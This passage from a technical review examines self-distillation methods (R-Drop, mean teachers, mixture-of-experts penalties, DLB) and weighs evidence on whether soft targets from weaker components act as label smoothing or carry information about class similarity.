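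On CIFAR-100, the full method reduced the error of a 110-layer ResNet from 25.33 to 21.62 per cent. The same branches and label losses without distillation reduced it only to 24.73 per cent, so distillation accounts for 3.1 of the 3.7 points. On ImageNet, the full method reduced ResNet-18's error by about one point, from 30.48 to 29.45 per cent, but Lan and colleagues do not separate the effect of distillation from that of the branches and label losses there.

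The teacher here is strong: without distillation, the combined output had an error of 21.84 per cent, almost three points lower than a single branch. The experiment shows that one network can contain a good teacher, with about 64 per cent more computation during training, but it provides little evidence about weak teachers.

Distillation also reduces the diversity among the branches that makes their combined output good. Lan and colleagues found that, throughout training, the branches' predictions differed less from one another than those of three independently trained networks. When they removed the shared layers, the average branch's error rose to 22.45 per cent, but the combined output's error fell from 21.03 to 20.57 per cent.

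### Sub-networks from dropout

Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step. Every step therefore trains a different sub-network, while the full network makes the predictions after training. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *R-Drop*, pass each example through the network twice. The two predictions come from the same weights and the same input, and differ only in which units are off. The loss is

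L = −log s₁(y) − log s₂(y) + (w/2) · [KL(s₁ ‖ s₂) + KL(s₂ ‖ s₁)]

where s(y) is the probability of the correct class and w sets the strength of the last term. Gradients flow through both outputs, so each sub-network is teacher and student at once.

The two KL divergences add up to

Σᵢ (s₁ᵢ − s₂ᵢ) · log(s₁ᵢ / s₂ᵢ)

Suppose the outputs are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), and the first class is correct. The KL divergences in the two directions sum to about 0.30, of which the correct class contributes only 0.015. Nearly all the penalty comes from disagreement about the wrong classes, which the label losses barely constrain.

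For small differences, half of this sum, averaged over the random choice of units, is approximately Σᵢ Var(sᵢ)/s̄ᵢ, where s̄ᵢ is the mean probability of class i. The term therefore penalises a network whose answer depends on which units are on, most heavily for classes with small probabilities.

Liang and colleagues wanted to reduce the mismatch between the sub-networks used in training and the full network used at inference. For a linear model with normalised weights, they prove that if the average KL divergence between sub-networks is at most ε, the training loss of the full model differs from the average loss of its sub-networks by at most a constant times √ε. The bound covers only training loss, so only the experiments can show whether the model does better on new data.

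On German-to-English translation, the method raised a transformer's BLEU score (overlap with reference translations, out of 100) from 34.64 to 37.25. Running each example twice without the KL term gave 34.93, and so did doubling the number of examples per step, so nearly all the gain came from making the sub-networks agree. The single model also outperformed an ensemble of six separately trained plain models, which scored 36.92.

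Gains on large pretrained models were smaller. The average score of RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, rose from 88.93 to 89.73 over eight language-understanding tasks, and the ImageNet accuracy of a vision transformer with 307 million parameters rose from 85.15 to 85.57 per cent. The method also improved language modelling on Wikipedia text, reducing perplexity from 18.87 to 18.07. For these tasks, Liang and colleagues compare the method only with ordinary training.

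They also paired sub-networks with different dropout rates, which makes one weaker than the other. Unequal strength had no advantage on the translation task, where the best of 15 combinations used a rate of 0.3 for both sub-networks.

### Sub-networks with skipped layers

In *Co-training 2^L Submodels for Visual Recognition*, Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2022) skip whole layers instead of single units. A network with L layers that can each be on or off has 2^L sub-networks. Each image passes through two random sub-networks, and each one trains on an equal mix of the label and the other's output. Unlike R-Drop, the method treats the target output as a constant, so gradients flow only into the student.

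In the largest vision transformer, a sub-network lacks 60 per cent of the layers on average, so both teachers would normally be less accurate than the full network that the training is meant to improve. The students are just as incomplete, though, and the full network benefits only because it shares their weights.

The largest transformer's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 84.9 to 85.5 per cent, while a small one's rose from 81.4 to 81.5, which is within the usual variation between runs. Touvron and colleagues conclude that larger models benefit more. But the share of skipped layers also rose with model size, from 5 to 60 per cent, so greater disagreement between the sub-networks could also explain the trend.

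The baseline for those figures processes each image once per epoch rather than twice. A better control, run at a lower image resolution, used two sub-networks per image but only label losses.

| Mixing weight on the other sub-network's output | Accuracy of the largest transformer (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 82.91 |
| 0.1 | 83.04 |
| 0.5 | 83.55 |
| 0.9 | 79.05 |

The soft targets raised accuracy by 0.6 points at the best setting and lowered it by nearly four at the highest. In another run, Touvron and colleagues used only the teacher's top answer instead and got the same accuracy, 83.5 per cent. The probabilities of the wrong classes therefore made no measurable difference in this case, which is hard to reconcile with the explanation given for mutual learning between two networks.

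With mutual learning, two separate copies of the largest transformer taught each other and reached 83.1 per cent, 1.8 points below plain training. Both copies used the plain model's training settings, so better tuning might have helped, but the gains mutual learning achieved on CIFAR-100 in 2017 don't carry over automatically to large transformers.

### Experts in one model

A mixture-of-experts model contains several sub-networks, called experts, and a gate that sets how much each contributes to the output for a given input. *MoDE* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adds a penalty on the mean squared difference between two experts' outputs, which pulls both towards each other. With more than two experts, the penalty pulls each one towards their average.

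The experts receive the same input but in effect train on different examples, because an expert that gets almost no weight for an example also gets almost no gradient from it. One expert's output can therefore contain information from examples that barely affected another's training, much as the teacher in Hinton and colleagues' speech experiment had been trained on recordings that the student had not. This makes a gain from distillation less surprising between experts than between two dropout sub-networks.

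On seven small datasets of numerical features, adding the penalty to the two-expert model raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.5 points, averaged over ten runs. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 75.45 to 78.24 per cent. English-to-German translation improved only from 29.10 to 29.48 BLEU.

Xie and colleagues also tested what happens when the penalty is far too strong, on one of the small datasets.

| Weight of the penalty | Inputs on which the two experts agree (%) | Accuracy of the whole model (%) |
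|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 94.50 |
| 0.01 | 61.25 | 96.25 |
| 100 | 100 | 94.50 |

The gain vanished when the experts fully agreed, because each had lost its speciality and choosing between them no longer made a difference. The rows differ by only seven of the 400 test examples, which could be chance. Still, the ten-run averages confirm the gain at moderate strength, and accuracy also fell back at high strength on a second dataset.

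The 2025 survey *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* lists the method among ways to transfer knowledge between experts. Xie and colleagues tested the method with two to ten experts and left large language models to future work.

### The previous training step

A teacher can also be the same network one training step earlier. *Self-Distillation from the Last Mini-Batch for Consistency Regularization* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes such a method, DLB. Half of each mini-batch, the small group of examples used for one weight update, appears again in the next. The network stores its predictions for that half, updates its weights, and then trains to match both the labels and, at temperature 3, the stored predictions, which receive no gradient. The old and new predictions differ by one weight update and by the random crops and flips applied to the image. The method needs no second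 network and hardly any extra memory. Shen and colleagues halved the number of training steps to make up for the repeated images.

On CIFAR-100, DLB reduced the error of six networks by an average of 1.9 points. Training with the repeated images but without the distillation loss reduced it by 0.8 points, so distillation accounts for the other 1.1. The proportions vary a lot between networks. Distillation accounted for 2.0 of the 2.3 points in ResNet-32, but only 0.4 of 1.6 in a wide ResNet.

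DLB's advantage grew when some training labels were wrong. It reduced the error on clean CIFAR-100 test images by 2.38 points when 10 per cent of the training labels were wrong, and by 4.44 points when 60 per cent were. It isn't clear why such a recent teacher should help, since it has trained on almost the same wrong labels as its student. One possibility is that memorising a wrong label requires a large change in the prediction for that image, and DLB penalises changes from one step to the next. This would also hinder learning correct labels, but those agree with what the network learns from similar images. Shen and colleagues did not run the repetition-only control with wrong labels, so the share of the improvement due to the soft targets is unknown.

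Including predictions from further back in training might protect better against wrong labels, because the network made some of them before it memorised the errors. *Deep Probabilistic Supervision for Image Classification* (2025) lists three earlier methods for training with wrong labels that replace or adjust the labels using a moving average of the model's own predictions. Corn and Weinshall's VISTA uses a similar average.

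### A running average of the weights

Instead of averaging predictions, Tarvainen and Valpola (2017), in *Mean teachers are better role models*, average the weights. After each training step, the teacher's weights θ′ move slightly towards the student's weights θ:

θ′ₜ = m · θ′ₜ₋₁ + (1 − m) · θₜ

With m = 0.999, the average reaches back about 1,000 steps, and with m = 0.9 about ten. The student learns from the labels and from the squared difference between its output and the teacher's. Gradients flow only into the student, and the teacher changes only through the averaging formula. The student and teacher also use different random crops and dropout. In Tarvainen and Valpola's tests, the method performed badly without at least one of these sources of noise.

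The method is designed for data with few labels. Its second loss needs no label, so it can use every image. The comparison includes a version without averaging, in which the current network is its own teacher under different noise.

| Data | Labels only, error (%) | Current network as teacher (%) | Averaged teacher (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, 250 of 73,257 images labelled | 27.77 | 9.69 | 4.35 |
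| House numbers, all labelled | 2.75 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 of 50,000 images labelled | 20.66 | 13.20 | 12.31 |
| CIFAR-10, all labelled | 5.82 | 6.06 | 5.94 |

The large gains in the first and third rows come partly from unlabelled images that the baseline never used. When every image had a label, averaging added nothing to the simpler version, and on CIFAR-10 neither beat plain training. Touvron and colleagues later found similar or worse results on ImageNet, where an averaged teacher lowered their largest transformer's accuracy from 84.9 to 83.4 per cent, even after some tuning of the average.

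This teacher isn't weak either. After an early phase, the averaged weights predict more accurately than the student's current ones. Tarvainen and Valpola use a lower m of 0.99 early on, when the average still contains poor weights from the start of training, so that the influence of those weights fades sooner.

Averaged teachers are now common in self-distillation for language and image models, where they mainly keep training stable. The teacher's advantage usually comes from extra material in its input, not from the averaging. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) compares three teachers for a language model that trains on its own answers. A frozen copy of the original model was stable but limited the student because the copy never improved. Using the current student as its own teacher made training diverge, because small random changes in token probabilities fed into the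 next targets and grew. A running average of the student was stable and gave the best results.

*PE-OPSD* (2026) reports a similar pattern for an image generator after 500 training steps. The best setting was m = 0.999, and a frozen teacher levelled off at a lower score. With m = 0.9, the teacher followed the student so closely that matching it was easy and taught the student nothing useful. The training loss fell quickly, but the images had obvious defects and scored below those of the original model.

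### Agreement is not accuracy

A teacher can be too similar to its student to regularise it. When their outputs are equal, the soft target adds nothing to the gradient, and the student learns only from the label. Fresh dropout masks, skipped layers and new image crops restore some disagreement at every step, whereas two experts under a strong distillation penalty have no such source of disagreement.

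When the teacher moves during training, a gap also remains between it and the student. *Know Thyself, Teach Thyself* (2026) analyses this gap for a language model with an averaged teacher. If each training step removes a fraction c of the remaining gap and the teacher's movement adds at most δ, the upper limit on the gap settles at δ/c instead of falling to zero. With c = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, it settles at 0.1.

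But the size of the gap between two components' predictions doesn't indicate which component is right. *Know Thyself, Teach Thyself* illustrates this with a question that has two possible answers. If the correct answer is switched, the teacher's and student's probabilities stay the same, and so does the KL divergence between them, but a target that was helpful becomes harmful. R-Drop's penalty is also zero when both sub-networks give the same wrong answer with the same confidence. Components of one network are especially likely to make the same mistake because they share training data, often share weights, and can memorise the same wrong label.

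The label loss is the only part of these methods that can correct a shared error, and it cannot do so where the label is missing or wrong. Tarvainen and Valpola warn of "confirmation bias", where the model's own targets get too much weight and prevent it from learning anything new. They address this by improving the teacher. *MOPDA* (2026), which trains a model to find defects in industrial products, also uses an averaged teacher (m = 0.999), but its distillation loss ignores any teacher's answer whose final verdict contradicts the label.

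## Soft targets as label smoothing that adapts to each example

A weaker component might help a stronger one simply because its targets are soft, regardless of what they contain about the task. Yuan and colleagues argued for this view in 2019, comparing distillation with label smoothing, which mixes the one-hot label with a uniform distribution and needs no teacher. If a weak teacher works in the same way, the accuracy of its predictions hardly matters, which would explain how they can improve a stronger model.

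### How label smoothing limits confidence

Christian Szegedy and colleagues introduced label smoothing in 2016 to make classifiers less confident. It replaces the one-hot label y with (1 − α)y + αu, where u is the uniform distribution over the classes and α is its share of the target. With 100 classes and α = 0.1, the correct class gets 0.9 + 0.1/100 = 0.901, and each of the other 99 gets 0.001.

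Cross-entropy is lowest when the output equals the target. The ratio of two softmax probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits, so the best gap between the correct logit and each of the others is log(0.901/0.001), or about 6.8. *Understanding and Improving Knowledge Distillation* (Tang, Shivanna and colleagues, 2020) gives the general formula for N classes as log(N(1 − α)/α + 1).

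Suppose the network gives all the wrong classes the same logit. On a one-hot label, widening the gap between the correct class's logit and the others always reduces the loss. For example, widening it from 6.8 to 10 reduces the loss from 0.104 to 0.0045. The loss on the smoothed label is lowest at a finite gap, so training has no incentive to widen the gap beyond that point. The same change from 6.8 to 10 raises this loss from 0.78 to 0.99.

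### The two losses side by side

Because cross-entropy is linear in its target, the label-smoothing loss splits into two parts:

H((1 − α)y + αu, s) = (1 − α) · H(y, s) + α · H(u, s)

The last term equals α · KL(u ‖ s) plus a constant. Label smoothing therefore minimises

(1 − α) · H(y, s) + α · KL(u ‖ s)

This is the distillation loss with the teacher's output t replaced by u, which is fixed in advance rather than produced by a trained network. Yuan and colleagues conclude that distillation is a learned form of label smoothing. Conversely, label smoothing is distillation from a virtual teacher that guesses at random and so has an accuracy of 1 per cent on CIFAR-100.

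This derivation is correct, but it concerns only the form of the losses and does not show that a real teacher's output has the same effect as a uniform one. To argue that it does, Yuan and colleagues point out that a teacher's softened output gets closer to uniform as the temperature rises. However, the distillation loss divides the student's logits by the same temperature, so at any temperature the second term is smallest when the student's logits match the teacher's up to a constant. A confident teacher therefore still pulls the student towards confident predictions at temperature 1. The argument works better for a barely trained teacher, because its logits are normally small and its outputs flat even at temperature 1, so matching them limits the student's confidence.

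### Reversed and defective distillation

In reversed distillation, the weaker network teaches the stronger one. Yuan and colleagues used MobileNetV2 to teach ResNet-18, which is about seven points more accurate. ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose by 1.41 points, from 75.87 to 77.28 per cent, averaged over three runs with a standard deviation of 0.28. When ShuffleNetV2, another compact network, was the teacher instead, the gain was 1.48 points. The stronger students DenseNet-121 and ResNeXt-29, which scored 79 and 81 per cent alone, gained less, between 0.50 and 0.79 points. Gains ranged from 0.21 to 0.92 points on CIFAR-10 and from 0.15 to 0.91 on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small images in 200 classes. Each student was compared with the same network trained on labels alone, so these results support claim (b).

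Defective distillation uses a barely trained teacher. The one-epoch ResNet-18, with 15.48 per cent accuracy, raised MobileNetV2's accuracy by 2.27 points, compared with 2.67 points when the same teacher was fully trained. An extra 60 points of teacher accuracy therefore improved the student by 0.4 points, which is about as much as results vary between runs. Teacher quality made more difference on Tiny-ImageNet, where a teacher with 9.41 per cent accuracy raised MobileNetV2 by 1.16 points and ShuffleNetV2 by 0.15, while the fully trained version raised them by 1.64 and 0.68.

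On CIFAR-100, the temperature of 20 keeps the one-epoch teacher's mistakes from ruining the student, even with a mixing weight of 0.95. By the high-temperature approximation, the teacher's pull on a logit is 1/(NT²), or 1/40,000, of the difference between the two networks' logits. Multiplying by T², which the published formula does not do, raises this to only 1/100. The label's pull on the correct logit can be as large as 0.05. Even with the T² factor, the label can therefore lift the correct logit up to about five units above the teacher's value, which will often be enough to make the correct class the student's top prediction.

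These experiments show that a teacher does not have to be more accurate than its student, but they do not show that softness alone produces the gain. With 100 classes, an accuracy of 15 per cent is fifteen times what guessing would achieve, and a network this accurate may already separate animals from vehicles. Its wrong answers could then still indicate which classes are similar. Ruling this out requires a teacher whose outputs contain no such information.

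### Distillation without a teacher

Yuan and colleagues propose two methods that need no separate teacher. In one, a network trains normally and then teaches a new copy of itself. The other uses a formula, called a virtual teacher, that gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, divides the rest equally among the wrong classes, and softens the result with a temperature of 20 or more. With 100 classes and a temperature of 20, the correct class gets about 0.016 and each of the others about 0.0099. The virtual teacher does not distinguish between wrong classes or between images of the same class.

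The table collects their CIFAR-100 results for two students. The figures in brackets are the teachers' own accuracies.

| Source of the added distribution | MobileNetV2 (%) | ResNet-18 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.38 | 75.87 |
| Uniform (label smoothing) | 69.32 | 77.26 |
| Virtual teacher | 70.88 | 77.36 |
| ResNet-50, partly trained (45.82) | 71.45 | 77.23 |
| ResNeXt-29, partly trained (51.94) | 71.52 | 77.28 |
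| The student's own design, fully trained | 70.96 | 77.10 |
| ResNet-50, fully trained (78.16) | 71.04 | 77.19 |
| ResNeXt-29, fully trained (81.03) | 71.65 | 77.84 |

The ResNet-18 column is good evidence for the smoothing view. Label smoothing did as well as every teacher except the fully trained ResNeXt-29, and it equalled the 77.28 per cent that ResNet-18 reached with MobileNetV2 as its teacher. In the MobileNetV2 column, label smoothing gained less than one point, while everything else gained at least 2.5.

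Poor tuning of the label-smoothing baseline could explain that second result. Yuan and colleagues chose the temperature and mixing weight for distillation by grid search, but they report no such search for label smoothing and mention only a strength of 0.1. At temperature 1, the virtual teacher would be equivalent to label smoothing, because the blended target has one value for the correct class and another for all the rest. Any advantage must come from its strength or its temperature. On CIFAR-100, the virtual teacher had a mixing weight of 0.95 with MobileNetV2 and ShuffleNetV2, and it beat label smoothing by 1.56 and 1.26 points. In the ten other comparisons, on three datasets, its weight was 0.1 and its lead was only 0.04 to 0.38 points. *Label Smoothing++* (2025) also describes the virtual teacher as similar to label smoothing with a mixing coefficient of 0.9. Much stronger label smoothing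 might have helped MobileNetV2 just as much.

The missing run matters because, as *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019) puts it, distillation is useful only if it improves on label smoothing, which is simpler and needs no teacher.

### Smoothing that differs between examples

Label smoothing assigns the same target to a clear photograph of a dog and a blurred one that might show a wolf. A teacher is usually more confident about the clear one. Zhang and Sabuncu (2020), in *Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing*, argue that soft targets help partly because of this variation in confidence. They measure a teacher's predictive uncertainty, which is the average entropy of its outputs on the training images, and its confidence diversity, which is how widely the probability it gives the correct class varies from image to image.

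In one experiment, a ResNet-34 was trained on CIFAR-100, and its outputs at a range of temperatures were used as the only targets for students of the same design. Uncertainty kept rising with temperature, but diversity levelled off at a temperature of about 2.5, roughly where the students' accuracy stopped improving. This is only a correlation, and very flat targets might have stopped the improvement for another reason, but it counts against the idea that softer targets are always better.

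Zhang and Sabuncu also derive both methods from a single statistical model. Suppose each image has its own distribution z over the classes, and its label is one random draw from z. Before the label is known, a Dirichlet distribution, which is a standard distribution over sets of probabilities, describes what one believes about z. It has one parameter a_c for each class c. Given the label y, the most probable z maximises

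log z_y + Σ_c (a_c − 1) · log z_c

If a_c − 1 equals β/N for every class and every image, this is label smoothing, and the uniform distribution has weight β/(1 + β) in the target. If a_c − 1 is instead proportional to the teacher's softened output for that image, this is distillation. Label smoothing therefore uses the same prior for every image, whereas distillation uses a separate prior for each image, given by the teacher.

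Zhang and Sabuncu's main experiment compares the two methods at equal average softness. Label smoothing gave the correct class a target of about 0.85, and they set the teacher's temperature so that the blended target averaged about the same. They trained ResNets and DenseNets five times each on CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and CUB-200, a set of photographs of 200 bird species. Self-distillation was more accurate than label smoothing in every case, and the pattern broadly held at two other strengths of smoothing. Average softness therefore can't explain the difference. But the teacher's targets, unlike the smoothed labels, also vary between images and distinguish between wrong classes.

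Beta smoothing tests the variation alone by treating all wrong classes equally. For each mini-batch, it draws random target confidences from a Beta distribution (a distribution over numbers between 0 and 1). It gives the highest to the image about which a running-average copy of the network is most confident, the next highest to the next image, and so on. With 100 classes, an easy image might get a target of 0.95 and a hard one 0.75, which correspond to logit gaps of about 7.5 and 5.7. Uniform smoothing with a target of 0.85 would give both images a gap of about 6.3.

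Beta smoothing beat label smoothing in every comparison except ResNet on CIFAR-100, and on CUB-200 it came close to self-distillation. When Zhang and Sabuncu assigned the random confidences without regard to the ranking, the results were generally much worse, so the amount of smoothing has to suit the image. They also used the running-average copy's predictions directly as soft targets for the ResNets, which did worse than Beta smoothing on all three datasets. In this case, the internal component was more useful for ranking images by difficulty than as a source of probabilities to imitate.

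The teacher's quality still mattered when its softness and diversity did not change. ResNet-34 did better with DenseNet, a stronger network, as its teacher than with a copy of itself. DenseNet did worse with ResNet-34 as its teacher than with a copy of itself, so a weaker teacher can help a student but help it less than an equally strong one would.

Zhang and Sabuncu measured calibration by grouping test predictions by confidence and averaging the difference between confidence and accuracy in each group. Label smoothing, Beta smoothing and self-distillation all reduced this error compared with one-hot training. Self-distillation generally reduced it much more than label smoothing did, and Beta smoothing did at least as well as self-distillation in most experiments. This result depends on applying the temperature only to the teacher, which is unusual. When they also divided the student's logits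 by the temperature, as in the standard loss, the student's calibration error was almost identical to its teacher's. When they applied it only to the teacher, setting the temperature too high made calibration worse again, because the targets became too unconfident.

Soft targets that vary between images also change how much each image contributes to training, as Tang and colleagues show. At temperature 1, the slope of the distillation loss for the correct logit equals the slope on the one-hot label multiplied by

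1 − α(1 − t_c)/(1 − s_c)

where t_c and s_c are the teacher's and student's probabilities for the labelled class. Let α be 0.5 and the student's probability 0.6. If the teacher's probability is 0.9, the factor is 0.875, but if it is 0.5, the factor is only 0.375. The student therefore learns less from images that the teacher finds hard. This would be useful where the label is wrong and the teacher has not memorised it, but it would also slow the learning of difficult images with correct labels.

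### Whether students take on their teacher's confidence

*Knowledge Distillation ≈ Label Smoothing* (Sultan, 2023) argues most directly against the smoothing view, by comparing the two losses. Label smoothing pulls the student towards the uniform distribution, which has the highest possible entropy, so it always makes the student less confident. A teacher's output can have any entropy, so distilling from a teacher that is more confident than the student would be alone should make the student more confident.

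Sultan tested this with two language models, BERT and its smaller version DistilBERT, on four text-classification tasks: deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases, whether a sentence answers a question, whether a film review is positive, and whether one sentence follows from another. The last task has three classes and the others have two. The table shows the average entropy of the predictions on test data at temperature 1. Lower entropy means more confident predictions.

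| Student and training | Paraphrase | Question | Review | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, labels only | 0.112 | 0.142 | 0.110 | 0.270 |
| DistilBERT, label smoothing | 0.690 | 0.675 | 0.445 | 0.810 |
| DistilBERT, taught by BERT | 0.055 | 0.121 | 0.059 | 0.189 |
| DistilBERT, taught by DistilBERT | 0.074 | 0.134 | 0.098 | 0.276 |
| BERT, labels only | 0.068 | 0.122 | 0.012 | 0.185 |
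| BERT, label smoothing | 0.516 | 0.653 | 0.438 | 0.477 |
| BERT, taught by DistilBERT | 0.095 | 0.083 | 0.095 | 0.204 |

Label smoothing raised the entropy of DistilBERT's predictions in every case, whereas distillation from BERT lowered it on all four tasks and distillation from a teacher of equal capacity lowered it on three. Sultan concludes that distillation is not a form of label smoothing, because the student learns the teacher's confidence as well as its knowledge.

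For strong and equal teachers, this refutes the claim that distillation works by making the student less confident. But DistilBERT, a weak teacher, made BERT less confident on three of the four tasks, though by far less than label smoothing did. DistilBERT alone was less confident than BERT on all four. These results are what we would expect if a weak teacher moderately limits its student's confidence. The large entropies under label smoothing are also partly due to the smoothing strengths, which were the ones that did best on validation data. For DistilBERT on the paraphrase task, that strength was 0.9, which leaves targets of 0.55 and 0.45.

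Sultan tuned label smoothing much more thoroughly than Yuan and colleagues did. In a second round of experiments, both methods had 1,960 combinations of settings, including 28 strengths of smoothing and, for distillation, seven temperatures. The weak teacher then raised BERT's accuracy by 0.3 or 0.4 points on each task, while label smoothing did not raise it on any. But each figure comes from a single training run, and the test sets are so small that sampling error alone is 0.4 to 0.9 points, so the experiment is much better evidence about confidence than about accuracy.

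Sultan's choice of tasks also limits what the paper can show about the teacher's knowledge. With two classes there is only one wrong answer, so a soft target cannot show which wrong answers are more plausible. It can only add a level of confidence for each example to the label. Any accuracy gains from distillation on the two-class tasks therefore cannot have come from similarities between wrong classes. The adaptive smoothing of Zhang and Sabuncu or the reweighting of Tang and colleagues would explain them better. Sultan accepts that smoothing adapted to each example is a different claim from the one the paper disputes, because it brings new information about the task into training.

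A student's confidence can also differ from its teacher's. After learning from a copy of itself, DistilBERT was more confident than that copy on three tasks in the table. Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023) compared teachers and students example by example in more than 20 settings in *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*. In image classification, students were often less confident than their teachers on examples where the teachers had low confidence. In most of the text tasks, students were more confident than their teachers where the teachers had high confidence. Distillation can therefore widen the differences in confidence between examples, whereas label smoothing aims at the same confidence for all of them.

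### Later comparisons with uniform targets

*When Does Label Smoothing Help?* finds that teachers trained with label smoothing produce worse students, and attributes this to the loss of information about which classes resemble each other. This suggests that the softness of a teacher's targets is not all that matters. *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) disputes the finding based on experiments in image classification and translation, and reports problems mainly when there are many classes or when some classes have very few examples.

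In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with teachers and students of the same design. On all of CIFAR-100, training on labels alone gave 74.42 per cent accuracy. Label smoothing raised this by 0.47 points and distillation by 2.12. When the student trained on a tenth of the images, the gains were 0.38 and 25.46 points. They reject the smoothing account mainly because distillation gained so much more in this second comparison. But the teacher there had trained on all the images, much like the one in Hinton and colleagues' speech experiment. Only the first comparison, which still favours distillation by about 1.7 points, applies to components that share their training data.

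Their students learned from the teacher's outputs alone, without labels. In one experiment, the student had about 77 times as many parameters as the teacher, and distillation beat ordinary training only when the student had less than about 70 per cent as much data as the teacher. With equal data, the teacher's outputs were a poor replacement for the labels. Yuan and colleagues had used weak teachers in addition to labels, so the two results are compatible.

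Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*. They replaced the teacher's output with a uniform distribution and kept everything else the same, which turns distillation into label smoothing. The table gives mean accuracies over ten runs, with the teacher and student sharing the same design. The decimals in the top row are mixing weights.

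| Data and network | Labels only (%) | Real teacher, best weight (%) | Uniform, 0.1 (%) | Uniform, 0.5 (%) | Uniform, 0.9 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, ResNet-18 | 95.2 | 95.4 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 95.5 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 60.5 | 60.5 | 60.7 | 60.6 | 58.0 |
| The same with stronger augmentation | 64.0 | 64.4 | 64.6 | 65.7 | 40.0 |
| Spoken commands, VGGish | 87.0 | 88.7 | 89.2 | 88.2 | 84.4 |
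| City sounds, VGGish | 79.5 | 79.6 | 80.8 | 80.6 | 58.5 |

At its best weight, the uniform target beat the real teacher in every row. The comparison is unfair to the teacher in the first two rows, because both teachers classified more than 99.9 per cent of their training images correctly with a loss close to zero, and the temperature was 1, so their "soft" targets were almost one-hot. The third row is better evidence, because stronger augmentation left that teacher with 84 per cent accuracy on its training images and much softer outputs. The uniform target still beat it by 1.3 points. The strength of smoothing also matters a lot, since a weight of 0.9 (last column) lowered accuracy by up to 24 points.

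Temperature may explain much of the disagreement between the two studies. Lanzillotta and colleagues tuned it for each dataset and found that higher values gave larger gains, whereas Mason-Williams and colleagues kept it at 1 in these experiments. Tuning both the teacher's temperature and the smoothing strength, on a task with many classes and a teacher weaker than its student, would test the original hypothesis much more directly than either study did.

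Lu and Liu reject the explanation that distillation helps language models by acting as label smoothing. They found that distillation helped most on tokens that are hard to predict, whereas they calculated from a formula that label smoothing should help most on easy ones. They did not train a model with label smoothing to check this.

An uninformed teacher can also contribute something other than softness. In *Random Teachers are Good Teachers* (2023), the teacher is a network with fixed random weights, and the student learns to match its outputs without any labels. A simple linear classifier then performs better on the student's internal features than on the teacher's features or the raw images. There were no labels to smooth and the teacher had learned nothing about the images, so the improvement must come from training one network to match another. The student started from weights close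 to the teacher's, much as an earlier copy of a network is close to a later one.

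## What the probabilities of the wrong classes carry

Label smoothing gives every wrong class the same probability, whereas a trained teacher gives some wrong classes far more than others. The older explanation of distillation is that these differences contain information about the task. If so, a weaker component's soft targets would do more than limit a stronger component's confidence, because they could also help it learn features it has not learned.

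### The missing digit

On MNIST, a teacher might give one handwritten 2 a one-in-a-million probability of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion probability of being a 7, and give another 2 the reverse. To see how much a student can learn from such differences, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training images. The teacher had trained on all ten digits, so its soft targets for the remaining images still included a probability for 3.

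The student made 206 errors on the 10,000 test images, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes. Most of these errors occurred because the bias for class 3, a constant added to that class's logit, was much too low, since no training image was a 3. When Hinton and colleagues raised it by 3.5, the student made 109 errors and recognised 98.6 per cent of the threes. They chose 3.5 using the test set, which makes the result look slightly better than it should, but a network cannot learn what a 3 looks like from a change to one constant. In a harder version of the experiment, the student trained only on 7s and 8s. After a similar correction, it classified about 87 per cent of all test digits correctly.

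Label smoothing could not have produced this result, because it would have given class 3 the same small probability for every image, and the student would have had no reason to respond to the shape of a 3. Soft targets can therefore carry information about the task. The experiment does not show that this information is useful when one component of a model teaches another, because this teacher had seen thousands of threes and the student none. *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) has the same imbalance. Its teachers memorised a whole dataset, and students trained on soft targets for part of it learned something about the examples they had not seen.

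Some of the detail in soft targets may also be noise, because ordinary training barely constrains the logits of very unlikely classes. Higher temperatures give those logits more influence. When Hinton and colleagues shrank the student to 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked better than higher ones.

### Separating confidence from class similarity

*Decoupled Knowledge Distillation* (2022) splits the distillation loss into a part about confidence and a part about the wrong classes. Let t_c and s_c be the teacher's and student's probabilities for the correct class. Let t̂ and ŝ be their distributions over the wrong classes alone, rescaled to add up to 1. Then

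KL(t ‖ s) = KL((t_c, 1 − t_c) ‖ (s_c, 1 − s_c)) + (1 − t_c) · KL(t̂ ‖ ŝ)

The first term depends only on how confident the teacher and student are in the correct class, and smoothing can imitate this part. The last term compares their rankings of the wrong classes, and its weight is 1 − t_c. The weight is 0.01 if the teacher gives the correct class 0.99, and 0.4 if it gives 0.6. A weaker component is often a less certain teacher, so it puts more emphasis on the wrong classes, whether or not it ranks them well. *Decoupled Knowledge Distillation* gives the two terms separate weights because the last one proved most useful on images that the teacher predicts well, where the standard loss gives it little weight.

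### Born-again networks and their two controls

Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) had already tried to separate these effects in *Born-Again Neural Networks*. They trained a network on labels, then trained a second one on the first network's outputs at temperature 1. The second network had the same design but started from new random weights. On CIFAR-100, it beat the first for all four DenseNets they tried. They also ran two controls, each removing a different part of the first network's output.

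Confidence weighting removes the wrong classes' probabilities from the student's targets. The student trains on one-hot labels, and the loss on each image is weighted in proportion to the teacher's top probability. An image with a top probability of 0.9 counts one and a half times as much as one with 0.6. If distillation works only by giving less weight to difficult images, confidence weighting should work equally well.

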